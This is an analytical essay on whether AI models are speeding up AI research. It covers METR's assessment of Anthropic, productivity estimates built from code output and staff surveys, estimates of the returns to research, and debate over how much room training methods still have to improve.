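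In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra reads the November assessment as showing that Anthropic has passed the factor of two. Anthropic itself said that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, in its S-1, the document US companies file before selling shares to the public. An estimate that could as easily be 1.3 as 3 is too uncertain to show whether a company is just above or just below 2.

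### From lines of code to research speed

Anthropic's figures for its own staff are much higher than a factor of two. Its engineers left more than 80% of the code to Claude and merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with using no AI, and the median answer was four times as much. By October, the average answer in informal emoji polls of staff was twelve times as much for the best internal model.

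None of these figures measures how fast the models improve. Thomas Kwa of METR calculated that an eightfold rise in code implies about 2.8 times the output per researcher (Kwa, 2026). Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on work that AI doesn't speed up, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. In the standard economic formula for combining two inputs, eight times the code then gives 8^0.5 times the output.

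The uplift hardly depends on how well code can replace other work. It is about 2.75 if code is a poor replacement and 3.1 if it is a good one. With a poor replacement, researchers move their time to other tasks once coding becomes easy, so AI must have made coding more than twenty times as fast for them to have written eight times as much code. If code is a good replacement, they code nearly all day, and a fourfold speed-up is enough.

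A larger worry is that a line of code in 2026 may be worth less than a line in 2024. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code the most, and adjusting for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write more lines for the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers added roughly 1.2 to 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Correcting for this with a factor from the middle of that range would lower the uplift to about two.

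People also use AI to build things they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws a diagram of all the tasks in a project. In a larger example from Anthropic, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors in April 2026, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes made these errors a thousand times rarer, but Anthropic probably would not have assigned someone to them for four years, so they did not save it four years of research.

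Kwa estimates that coding agents alone make researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions. A researcher who produces 2.5 times as much still has to wait for experiments, and the laboratory still has to wait for training runs. The table below shows the simplest version of the calculation. Its last row assumes that research and training compute previously contributed equally to the growth of effective compute.

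| Quantity | Times the old value | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer | 8 | |
| Output per researcher | 2.8 | Half the work was not coding |
| Pace of algorithmic progress | 1.8 | Experiment compute grows no faster than before |
| Growth of effective compute | 1.4 | Training compute grows no faster than before |

Cotra works through the same steps in reverse. If AI doubled the growth of effective compute, algorithmic progress must have been about two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter about equally, the uplift to labour must be the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra thinks the uplift by October may have been about ten times. That is close to the twelve times from the emoji polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

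An uplift of ten is four times Kwa's 2.5. Part of the gap exists because Kwa's figure covers the second quarter of the year, before the newest internal models, and ignores any help with work other than coding. If AI had made that other work just 1.3 times as fast, the 2.8 in the table would become 3.2. The rest of the gap suggests that AI caused less of the acceleration than METR guesses, that the index overstates the acceleration, or that researchers now get far more help than the code figures from spring indicate.

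Greenblatt had thought even a fourfold uplift, taken literally, was very unlikely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that Anthropic would then be equally happy to give up AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. He had also expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, so METR's result was well above what a careful sceptic had predicted.

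### Self-reports and judgement

Developers can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster or slower. In the 2025 trial, METR randomly chose the tasks on which open-source developers could use AI. The developers believed AI had sped them up by about 20%, but it had slowed them down by about 20%. The models were far weaker than today's, and some developers had little experience with the tools, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026. But the gap between their estimates and METR's measurements is still a reason to discount the fourfold and twelvefold answers.

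METR has not been able to repeat the trial with newer models because too many developers did not want to work without AI. That preference is some evidence that the tools now help. In a later METR survey, engineers and researchers reported an average uplift of about 2x, half the median at Anthropic.

Anthropic had already relied on a staff survey in its risk report of February 2026. In a review that May, METR (2026) concluded that the results were little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. Anthropic accepts some of this criticism. It expects the true uplift in March was somewhat below four, and says that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity.

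The quality of the work is also hard to judge from automatic checks. METR examined code that AI agents had written to fix real bugs in open-source projects, and found in a March 2026 note that about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been good enough for the projects' maintainers. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions and counted one as successful if the agent clearly finished the task without needing correction. Many of Anthropic's staff believe that Claude's code is now about as good as their own.

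Anthropic's evidence is weakest on research judgement. In the test described earlier, the best model succeeded 64% of the time, but Anthropic had picked those moments because the researcher had taken a wrong turn, so a suggestion could win just by avoiding a known mistake. Where the researcher had chosen well, the rate was only about 20%.

In everyday work, researchers don't know beforehand whether they are about to take a wrong turn. If they took one at one decision in ten, the model's suggestion would be better about 24% of the time overall, and a laboratory that always followed it would make worse decisions. The suggestions could still help a researcher who can tell the good ones from the bad. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months is more informative than either figure alone, because Anthropic compared the models on the same set of moments.

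### Discoveries outside the laboratories

If AI makes research much faster, more discoveries should appear in public. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) compares the rate of discovery before and after January 2026 in computer security, mathematics and algorithm optimisation.

Disclosures of security vulnerabilities have risen steeply. The developers of OpenSSL, a program that encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 in roughly the first seven months of 2026. METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of the 39. Disclosed vulnerabilities in the web browser Firefox rose from 210 to 342 over the same periods. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used grew much more slowly, perhaps partly because attacks can come months or years after a flaw becomes public.

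Mathematics had also sped up, though METR found it hard to say by how much. The number of new combinatorics papers doubled between January and July, but that doesn't show that people were discovering more. AI had also helped solve three problems from well-known lists of open questions, which METR considers weak evidence of acceleration.

METR tracked seven long-running measures of optimisation, and none showed a clear acceleration. AI's five contributions to a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible accounted for a fairly small share of the total progress. In a similar contest for training an image classifier, an AI system cut the record time by about 23%, but improvements of that size are not unusual there. The chess program Stockfish kept improving at about the same rate as it had since 2013, with almost no credited AI help.

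This result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that AI has greatly accelerated research, because the feedback loop requires more efficient algorithms. METR calls it "somewhat of a puzzle" and offers several explanations. Laboratories may be keeping their best improvements secret, or people may have spent much more on using AI to look for vulnerabilities. Models may also be better at finding bugs than at finding faster algorithms, or the records may be too poor to show a change.

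Secrecy could well explain why the public record for training methods is flat, since Anthropic redacted that kind of information from METR's assessment. It is a poor explanation for the flat record in chess programs, which AI companies have no evident reason to keep secret. Low spending may be a better one. If so, the flat curves reflect problems that received little AI labour, and they are weaker evidence about laboratories that run agents around the clock.

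### Figures from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published some gains from using AI on their own systems. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, had made an important calculation in its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, which is a low estimate, the field makes a 1% gain in a little over three days.

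OpenAI's example is more recent and larger. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored the training of a component that speeds up text generation in the company's models, increasing its efficiency by more than 15%. This lowers the cost of running AI models as researchers, but not necessarily the cost of training the next model.

OpenAI also reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become far more valuable in research. But the share must have started at 1% or less, since it cannot exceed 100%. OpenAI is clearly using much more AI, but neither this figure nor the efficiency gains show how much faster its models are improving, so they cannot confirm METR's result for a second company.

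### What two years of data can show about a trend

Growing use of AI in research does not necessarily mean faster progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that more automation may be needed just to keep the current pace as research gets harder. If METR is right, automation at Anthropic has been accelerating progress for about a year.

Progress can also speed up for reasons that do not repeat. Epoch AI tested for acceleration by fitting several curves to measures of AI capability and checking how well each curve predicted results that had not been used to fit it. Three of the four measures, including Epoch's own index and METR's time horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration. Progress apparently sped up because of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Such an invention can speed up progress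 for a while whether or not AI helped to make it, and progress may slow again once developers have gained most of the benefit.

METR compared a single year with a nineteen-month baseline, and the same total progress for that year is consistent with very different futures. If Anthropic's pace doubled in October 2025 and stayed there, by October 2026 it would have made as much progress as in 24 months at the old pace. It would have made the same amount if the pace had climbed steadily from one to three times the old rate over the year, or if a single breakthrough had brought a year's worth of progress at once and the old pace had then resumed.

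The newer internal models make the single-breakthrough explanation less likely. It is harder to tell whether the pace doubled and then held steady or kept climbing. Halfway through the year, the two would have differed by only three months' worth of progress at the old rate, and the index depends so much on how hard tests are spaced that a gap of that size could easily fail to show up. The next models will be more informative, because between October 2026 and April 2027 Anthropic would make 12 months' worth of progress at the old rate if the doubled pace held steady, 21 if the pace kept climbing, and 6 if it had fallen back to the old rate.

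## What estimates of the returns to research show, and the data they lack

The next models will show whether Anthropic's pace is holding, but not whether progress would keep accelerating on a fixed number of chips. That depends on the returns to research, r, which researchers try to estimate from past progress. Published estimates range from about 0.5 to 4, and the newest ones for language models are close to 1, the value above which progress would accelerate rather than fade.

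### Two growth rates

Since r is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles, the simplest estimate divides the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency doubles twice in a year and effort doubles once, r is 2. Cunningham and colleagues show that this ratio is exact in the Jones model as long as efficiency grows at a steady rate. Effort then grows just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of research, so we can use its growth rate to measure how fast the difficulty rises.

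When progress is speeding up, effort has grown by more than progress has, so the ratio comes out too low. If METR is right about Anthropic, data from the past year would understate r for this reason. The data would overstate r if the measure of effort left out the work that AI did.

Effort is the harder of the two to measure, because it combines people, chips for experiments and chips that run AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share of research spending. A company that spends sensibly shifts money between inputs until an extra dollar buys the same amount of research from each, so an input's share indicates how much it matters. Suppose a third of the budget pays for staff, whose number doubles every year, and two thirds pay for chips, whose number quadruples. Effort then doubles 1⅔ times a year, so it slightly more than triples.

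Few people outside the laboratories know their budgets, so most estimates of r have used something easier to count, such as researchers or published papers.

### Estimates from before coding agents

In 2024, Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI compared gains in software efficiency with the number of researchers in several fields. In image recognition, the compute needed for a given result halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Their central estimate of r for this field was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought's 2025 report uses these results and also lists Epoch's central estimates for four other kinds of software.

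| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed, not compute) | 1.6 |
| Programs that test whether a logical formula can be true | 3.5 |

Four of the five are above 1, but none is about language models, and r clearly differs a lot between fields.

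Forethought also makes a cruder estimate of r for algorithms in general. The median algorithm in one large survey improved by 28% a year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of around 4. The number of people working on any particular algorithm may have grown at a very different rate, and Forethought warns against relying on this estimate.

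Forethought then adjusted the estimates by judgement. Better prompts and tools improve a model further after training, which might up to double r. Some advances also let models do new things instead of doing old things with less compute, which might double r again. With these allowances, Forethought's best guess was an r of 1 to 4. It lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a laboratory with a fixed number of chips, because past researchers always had a growing number of chips for experiments. At 0.5, each doubling of efficiency would take twice as long as the one before. At 2, each would take about 30% less time than the one before. The range therefore covers both a feedback loop that fades quickly and one that accelerates.

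Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for language models later in 2025. When they measured research effort by the number of published papers, even the low end of their 90% range was above 1. They also measured effort by OpenAI's staff and compute spending since late 2022. Each year, staff grew about 2.3-fold and compute spending about 3.7-fold, while efficiency roughly tripled. With two thirds of the weight on compute, r comes to about 0.95. The different measures of effort put the two estimates on opposite sides of the threshold, even though both concern the same technology. Ho and Whitfill also calculated that a fixed supply of chips could cut the effective returns to a third, which would put all of their estimates below 1.

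The most recent estimate, by Tadepalli, is also inconclusive. Tadepalli's model tracks efficiency and capability separately. In many simulations with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges, acceleration sustained itself 49% of the time. Capability progress was probably fast enough for this, but efficiency progress was borderline. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the result, more than any other input.

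### How fast efficiency grows

Most calculations start from another Epoch AI estimate, that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level fell by about two thirds a year between 2012 and 2023, so efficiency tripled annually. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time was 5 to 14 months, which means efficiency grew between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year. If research effort tripled every year, r would be about 0.5 at the low end of that growth range and 1.5 at the high end. Uncertainty about this estimate alone therefore leaves open whether r is above 1.

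Newer estimates of how fast training efficiency grows have widened the range. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate of 3.5-fold a year for all stages of training together and another, published by Ho in February 2026, of tenfold a year. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found much slower growth for pre-training, the first and longest stage, and the rate depended on model size. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs and 1.5-fold for small ones.

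This dependence on size matters for r because many improvements do little for small models and a lot for large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example based on "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each word. The design might save 10% of the compute in a small training run and 75% in one 100,000 times as large. If a laboratory adopts it and then trains ever larger models, the saving grows every year without any new discovery. An estimate of efficiency growth attributes the whole saving to research. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips would get only the smaller saving, so its r would be lower than the historical figures imply.

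Davidson thinks the resulting error is small, because AI companies probably measure progress every few months, and their training compute grows little in that time. The correction is easier to see over a full year. In Davidson's example, a company trains a model in 2026 with three times the compute it used in 2025, and its old methods would have needed ten times the 2025 amount to match the result. The usual calculation divides ten by three, giving an efficiency gain of about 3.3-fold. To measure the gain more fairly, the company would train a model with the new methods on only the 2025 amount of compute, then work out how much the old methods would need to match that model. They would need 2.5 times as much, so the gain is 2.5-fold.

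In Davidson's hypothetical example, that correction lowers r by about a quarter, from 1.2 to 0.9. The correction should be smaller for a company that measures every few months, but even a modest one matters when r is near the threshold. It is probably larger for public estimates that span a decade, because compute grew enormously between the discovery of a method and the last model in the data.

Past researchers may also have favoured methods for large models because they expected to have more compute each year. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a laboratory with a fixed supply of compute would have good reason to look for methods that work at its existing scale, and might find many. Historical data cannot show how many, because no leading laboratory has worked with a fixed supply.

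### The September 2026 calibration

An r above 1 makes progress accelerate only if AI does all the research and its workforce grows in proportion to efficiency. Neither is true yet. Cunningham and colleagues therefore estimate the strength of the loop as it is now, by multiplying three quantities:

returns to research × capability gained from efficiency × research effort gained from capability

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. With full automation and a proportional workforce, the last two quantities multiply to 1, so the condition is again r > 1.

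They use a value of 1 for the returns to research because efficiency and research effort grow at about the same rate. Epoch estimates that efficiency triples every year. Research effort also roughly triples, since staff at the leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold.

They use 6.5 for the capability gained from efficiency. They base this on how ECI scores rise with training compute, assuming that doubling efficiency helps as much as doubling compute. At this value, doubling either adds about 4.5 ECI points, and gaining one point takes about 15% more efficiency.

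They found almost no evidence on how much research effort a more capable model adds, so they calculated how much it would have to add, which is 1 divided by 6.5, or about 15%, for each ECI point. With an r of 1, a 15% gain in efficiency makes further progress about 15% harder, and the better model has to offset that. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

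They estimate how close AI is to this threshold by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit then. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the loop has a strength of a little under 0.6. On these numbers, AI is speeding up research, but the acceleration would fade without more people and chips.

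Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very probably too high. Thomas Kwa's estimate of a 2.5-fold uplift, based on Anthropic's code output, would give only 6% per point. Both uplift figures also describe researchers' output, which overstates the gain in research effort unless experiments grow as well. In addition, the 16 points are for Opus 4.8, but the survey asked about Mythos Preview.

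The mismatch could make the 9% estimate too high or too low, but the other problems all suggest it is too high. However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is rising. If it rose steadily from zero, the latest points would be worth about twice the average, or 17%, which is above the threshold. With Kwa's figure, they would be worth about 11%. Whether the loop sustains itself depends on the value of the latest points, which the public data do not show.

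Cunningham and Whitfill, in a note for METR, call the calibration very loose and describe it as a first draft.

### How easily the verdict changes

The table below uses Cunningham and colleagues' formula to calculate variants they did not publish. Each variant changes only one or two of their numbers. Their own estimate, for comparison with the last column, is 9%.

| Assumption | r | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
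|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.0 | 15% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 2.1 | 7% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold, and each doubling adds fewer points | 2.1 | 11% |
| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 0.8 | 18% |
| Research effort grows 4.3-fold a year, not threefold | 0.8 | 20% |

Replacing the threefold gain in efficiency with Ho's tenfold gain is enough to reverse the conclusion. Tenfold growth means 2.1 times as many doublings a year as threefold growth, so r rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. This assumes that the growth of research effort, the figure of 6.5, and the 9% estimate stay the same.

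The 6.5 probably shouldn't stay fixed. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. If efficiency also grew tenfold, effective compute grew much faster than the calibration assumes. That faster growth produced the same rise in the models' scores, so each doubling of effective compute must have added fewer points. Lowering the 6.5 to about 4.4 to match puts the threshold at 11%, and the original conclusion still holds.

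The figure for growth in research effort may also be out of date, because it comes mostly from years in which laboratories ran few AI researchers. OpenAI has since reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months. Suppose that running AI researchers takes up 10% of a laboratory's research spending (an invented figure) and grows 100-fold in a year while everything else triples. Total effort then grows 4.3-fold, and the threshold rises to 20%. If efficiency also grows tenfold, the threshold is about 10%, only slightly above the estimate.

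The calibration is therefore too imprecise to show which side of the threshold AI research is on. It is more useful for showing which measurements would settle the question and that they must all come from the same period.

### Naam's case for a weak loop

The technology writer Ramez Naam uses the same economic model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), but concludes that the loop is much further from sustaining itself and would have to be five to ten times stronger to do so. If r is 1 and the 6.5 figure is right, his estimate implies that an ECI point adds only 1.5 to 3% to research effort.

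Cunningham and colleagues offer a second way to estimate this gain, which can produce figures that low. Older data on the trade-off between better models and longer running times suggest that one more ECI point is worth about as much as 15 to 30% more AI labour. If a laboratory spends 10% of its research budget on AI labour, this adds 1.5 to 3% to its research as a whole. To reach the threshold of 15%, it would have to spend at least half of that budget on AI labour.

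This method probably misses some of the benefit of a better model. It measures that benefit by how many extra copies of the old model would do the same work, but no number of copies can do a task that the old model could not do at all. The trade-off data also date from 2023, before agents did any serious research.

Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises the rest of Naam's case. Naam argues that AI can still automate only short pieces of research, and that returns diminish, so each gain in capability speeds up research less than the one before and faster progress needs exponentially more money and compute. Naam also saw no sign yet that progress was accelerating.

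Some of the best evidence for diminishing returns comes from a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe. METR let AI agents work on the public contest to train a small language model quickly, and compared their costs with those of the human contributors, who needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' first improvements cost less than that, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. However, the cost curve comes from a single run, and it shows the effect of spending more on the same model. The feedback loop depends on whether the next model can find improvements that this one missed.

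*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts of the length of task that AI can complete with OpenAI's and Google's internal data on their own work. At a success rate of 80%, forecasts that convert ECI scores into METR time horizons are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. The task length in OpenAI's data also grew much more slowly between June and October than such forecasts predict. This is good evidence that benchmark results overstate how much research AI can do alone, but weaker evidence about how much AI helps, because a researcher can get a lot done by giving an agent many short tasks.

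Naam's claim that progress was not accelerating has held up less well. He made it in September, before METR's assessment of Anthropic appeared in November. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who also doubt that an intelligence explosion is near, agree that progress has accelerated. They find that each unit of progress takes more to achieve than the last, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

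A laboratory that had automated its research would still speed up as ideas got harder to find, as long as r stayed above 1. Naam's argument holds only if returns diminish steeply. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR found no diminishing returns at Anthropic strong enough to prevent further acceleration, but the analysis behind this finding is among the parts that Anthropic redacted.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel answers Naam's side of the debate by comparing AI research with mathematics. In an essay quoted by Smith, Patel writes that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. He expects models to make similar progress in AI research because its results are also easy to check. For example, researchers can test a new training method by measuring how well the model predicts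 text it has not seen.

One objection is that someone must first define a measure worth improving, and that this is most of the work. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replies that good measures of general ability already exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text. A laboratory could also measure how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game.

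If Patel is right, a more capable model will soon add much more to research effort than it does now, and the 9% will rise. The comparison is weak evidence about r, because mathematicians can move on to another problem when one gets too hard, but AI researchers have to keep improving the efficiency of the same process.

### Ho and Whitfill's criticism

Ho and Whitfill doubt that anyone can settle the value of r with the existing data, including the data behind their own estimates. Counts of papers leave out ideas from other fields. For example, language models use "residual connections", which let information skip layers of a network and owe much to work on image recognition. Counts of a laboratory's staff and chips leave out the academic research it builds on. Academic staff and computing have probably grown more slowly than companies' have, so including them would lower the measured growth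 of research effort and raise the estimate of r.

The data on efficiency are just as limited. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for the whole period, so they had to assume steady progress, although reasoning models may have sped it up partway through. An average cannot show whether r is falling, which a laboratory would most want to know before automating its research.

They are also uneasy about the Jones model itself. Economists developed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but an intelligence explosion would multiply the AI workforce many times over within a few years. The equation sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it predicts that a large enough workforce would achieve any amount of progress almost immediately. That prediction would be wrong even with a better estimate of r, because researchers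 have to wait for one experiment to finish before they can design the next.

Ho and Whitfill therefore want experiments, and propose three:

- Train models with old and new methods on old and new data, to find out how much of the gain in efficiency comes from data alone.
- Give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets, and see how much the smaller budgets hold them back.
- Test whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones.

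If most of the gain came from better data, they would think an intelligence explosion less likely. If small budgets hardly slowed researchers down, or small tests reliably predicted large results, a fixed supply of chips would matter less.

Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, have since run a version of the data experiment, using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They compared public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. By Ho and Whitfill's reasoning, this counts against an intelligence explosion. Patel disagrees because the data improved mainly through better filtering and better ways of generating artificial text, which AI researchers work on and AI might be able to do too. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering gives a one-time boost, in which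 case it would do little to sustain acceleration even if AI did all of it. The experiment could not include the laboratories' private data, which may have improved in other ways.

Running the budget experiment with human researchers is expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving AI agents different amounts of compute instead, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Managers' answers would have the same weaknesses as other staff surveys, but no laboratory has published any such answers.

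Testing a method at full size is harder for outsiders, because it takes as much compute as training a leading model. Only a few companies can afford that, and they have usually done much of the work already.

### Missing measurements

Most of the numbers that would narrow the range for r exist inside the laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues listed measurements they think companies could share. The table gives those that matter most for the calibration.

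| Measurement | What is public | Who could supply the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024 | Outsiders' estimates | Each developer; METR has seen Anthropic's figures |
| Shares of research spending on staff, experiments and AI labour | Headcounts, and estimates of how some companies divide their compute | Each developer, from its accounts |
| Compute used to run AI researchers | A few growth figures and ratios from OpenAI | Each developer |
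| Efficiency gains at several sizes of model | Academic experiments, mostly on smaller models | Each developer, from its tests before large training runs |
| Research effort gained per ECI point | Staff surveys and counts of code | Probably nobody yet, since it would take a controlled trial |

Training compute comes first because every estimate of efficiency growth depends on it. If outsiders don't know how much compute went into a new model, they cannot tell whether it improved on the last one because of better methods or a bigger training run.

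In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no public data on what laboratories spent running AI for research. OpenAI has since published its agents' usage relative to the cost of human labour. This figure helps, but it leaves out experiments, which use most of a laboratory's research computing. A company could spend as much on agents as on staff and still devote only a small part of its research budget to them.

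The effect of a better model on research is the only item that a laboratory could not look up. It could measure this effect by giving some teams a new model a few weeks before the others and comparing their progress. Competing companies may not want to delay access for half of their researchers to get this measurement, although they often release new models to staff in stages anyway.

Laboratories have a commercial reason for secrecy, and Anthropic said it made its redactions to avoid helping competitors. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is sceptical of this explanation and notes that the company was about to sell shares to the public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Both competition and the share sale may be relevant. Competitors could learn how much they need to spend to keep up from the size of a training run, and which approaches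 are working from a division of the research budget. Investors would read a low r as a forecast of slower growth.

The argument for secrecy is much weaker for growth rates than for methods. To estimate r, outsiders need to know how many times efficiency and research effort each doubled over the same period, not how a company made its training more efficient or how many chips it owns. Efficiency gains would ideally be measured at a fixed amount of compute, as Davidson proposes. A company could publish the two numbers of doublings and let an outside evaluator such as METR check them against its records.

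## How much room simple training methods leave for improvement

Even an exact value of r would describe only current AI research. Because r falls as methods approach the best possible ones, how long any acceleration lasts depends on how much methods can still improve. One argument that they can improve a lot starts from how simple today's training methods are.

### How a frontier model learns

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program measures the error, or loss, as the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually follows. If that probability was 60%, the loss is 0.5, and if it was 1%, the loss is 4.6. The program then calculates how a tiny change in each of the model's weights, its billions of adjustable numbers, would change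 the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Pre-training repeats this over trillions of tokens.

Reinforcement learning follows. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem and a checking program accepts three. Training makes the tokens in those three attempts more likely and those in the other five less likely. In the basic version, each attempt gets a single score, though it can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Every token in a successful attempt therefore gets the same credit, whether it belongs to the decisive step or to a mistake the model later corrected.

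The core code for pre-training a language model is short. nanoGPT, a program by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, defines and pre-trains a model like GPT-2 in about 600 lines. Frontier developers need far more code, but much of it prepares data and keeps thousands of chips working together. The learning method is crude compared with how a person studies. During pre-training, a model doesn't choose what to read, go back over a hard passage or stop to test an idea.

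### The argument from simple methods

The argument has three premises:

1. Crude methods already produce very capable models.
2. Researchers have tried only a small part of the possible alternatives.
3. If so, the best method found so far is probably far from the best possible.

The conclusion is that large gains probably remain.

Several writers have published parts of this argument. In a note on how well agents optimise training code, METR (2026) took the roughly 700-fold improvement since GPT-2 as a sign that many more efficiencies remain. The AI researcher Hans Gundlach, in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), thinks it entirely possible that training efficiency will improve by several more factors of ten before progress levels off. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) reaches a larger figure by comparing AI training with human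 learning.

Steven Byrnes takes the other side in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), which describes two schools of thought about machine learning. One is that any method has a very large number of possible improvements, which take thousands of person-years to find and together add up to orders of magnitude. The other, which Byrnes favours, is that researchers soon get close to the best a given approach can do with the available data and hardware.

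The first premise is consistent with both schools of thought. A crude method might work well because the problem is forgiving and better methods would work even better, or because it already captures most of the possible gain. The argument therefore depends on the other two premises.

A common objection to the second premise is that researchers have already tried many elaborate methods, and simpler ones worked better. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made this case in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built their own knowledge of the problem into their programs, but general methods that could use more computing power eventually beat them. Today's methods may therefore be simple because the elaborate alternatives performed worse.

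But Sutton's examples are much stronger evidence against building in human knowledge than against better general methods. The Transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models, is a general method that replaced an older one. Sutton also attributes the pattern to the falling price of computing, which soon makes a clever shortcut unnecessary. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips could not count on that. If it had abundant AI labour, it could also write and maintain methods too elaborate for people to manage. The bitter lesson is therefore weakest when chips are fixed and AI labour is abundant, which is the situation that matters most for self-sustaining acceleration.

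### What the GPT-2 record measures

The 700-fold figure for GPT-2 refers to a fall in training time on the same hardware (METR, 2026). It comes from the economist Parker Whitfill, who estimated the fall at 707-fold. Compute fell by less, because only part of the gain comes from doing fewer calculations. The rest comes from getting the same chips to calculate faster, for example by using less precise numbers.

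Whitfill and Gundlach agree fairly closely on the first part, finding that the number of calculations fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or 27-fold to 41-fold over seven years. Whitfill's total then implies that the same chips also do the work roughly 20 times as fast. Gundlach puts that speedup at only a little over twofold, and the whole reduction in cost at about 75-fold.

Karpathy has published a similar number, but it measures the fall in training cost, including the effect of cheaper hardware. In a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), he compares the $43,000 it cost to train GPT-2 in 2019 with the $73 it now costs to train a model that does better on a set of 22 tests. Byrnes roughly breaks this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from hardware, 8 from better training text, 2.5 from using the chips more efficiently and 5 from better learning algorithms.

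By these estimates, the learning method itself has become perhaps 5 to 40 times as efficient since 2019. That is a large gain for seven years, but it gives much less reason than a 700-fold gain to expect further improvement by many orders of magnitude.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly, shows in more detail where such gains come from. Contestants train a model on eight chips of a fixed type until its loss falls to 3.28, which is equivalent to choosing among about 27 equally likely tokens. The starting code of May 2024, which Gundlach considers already highly optimised, took 45 minutes. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

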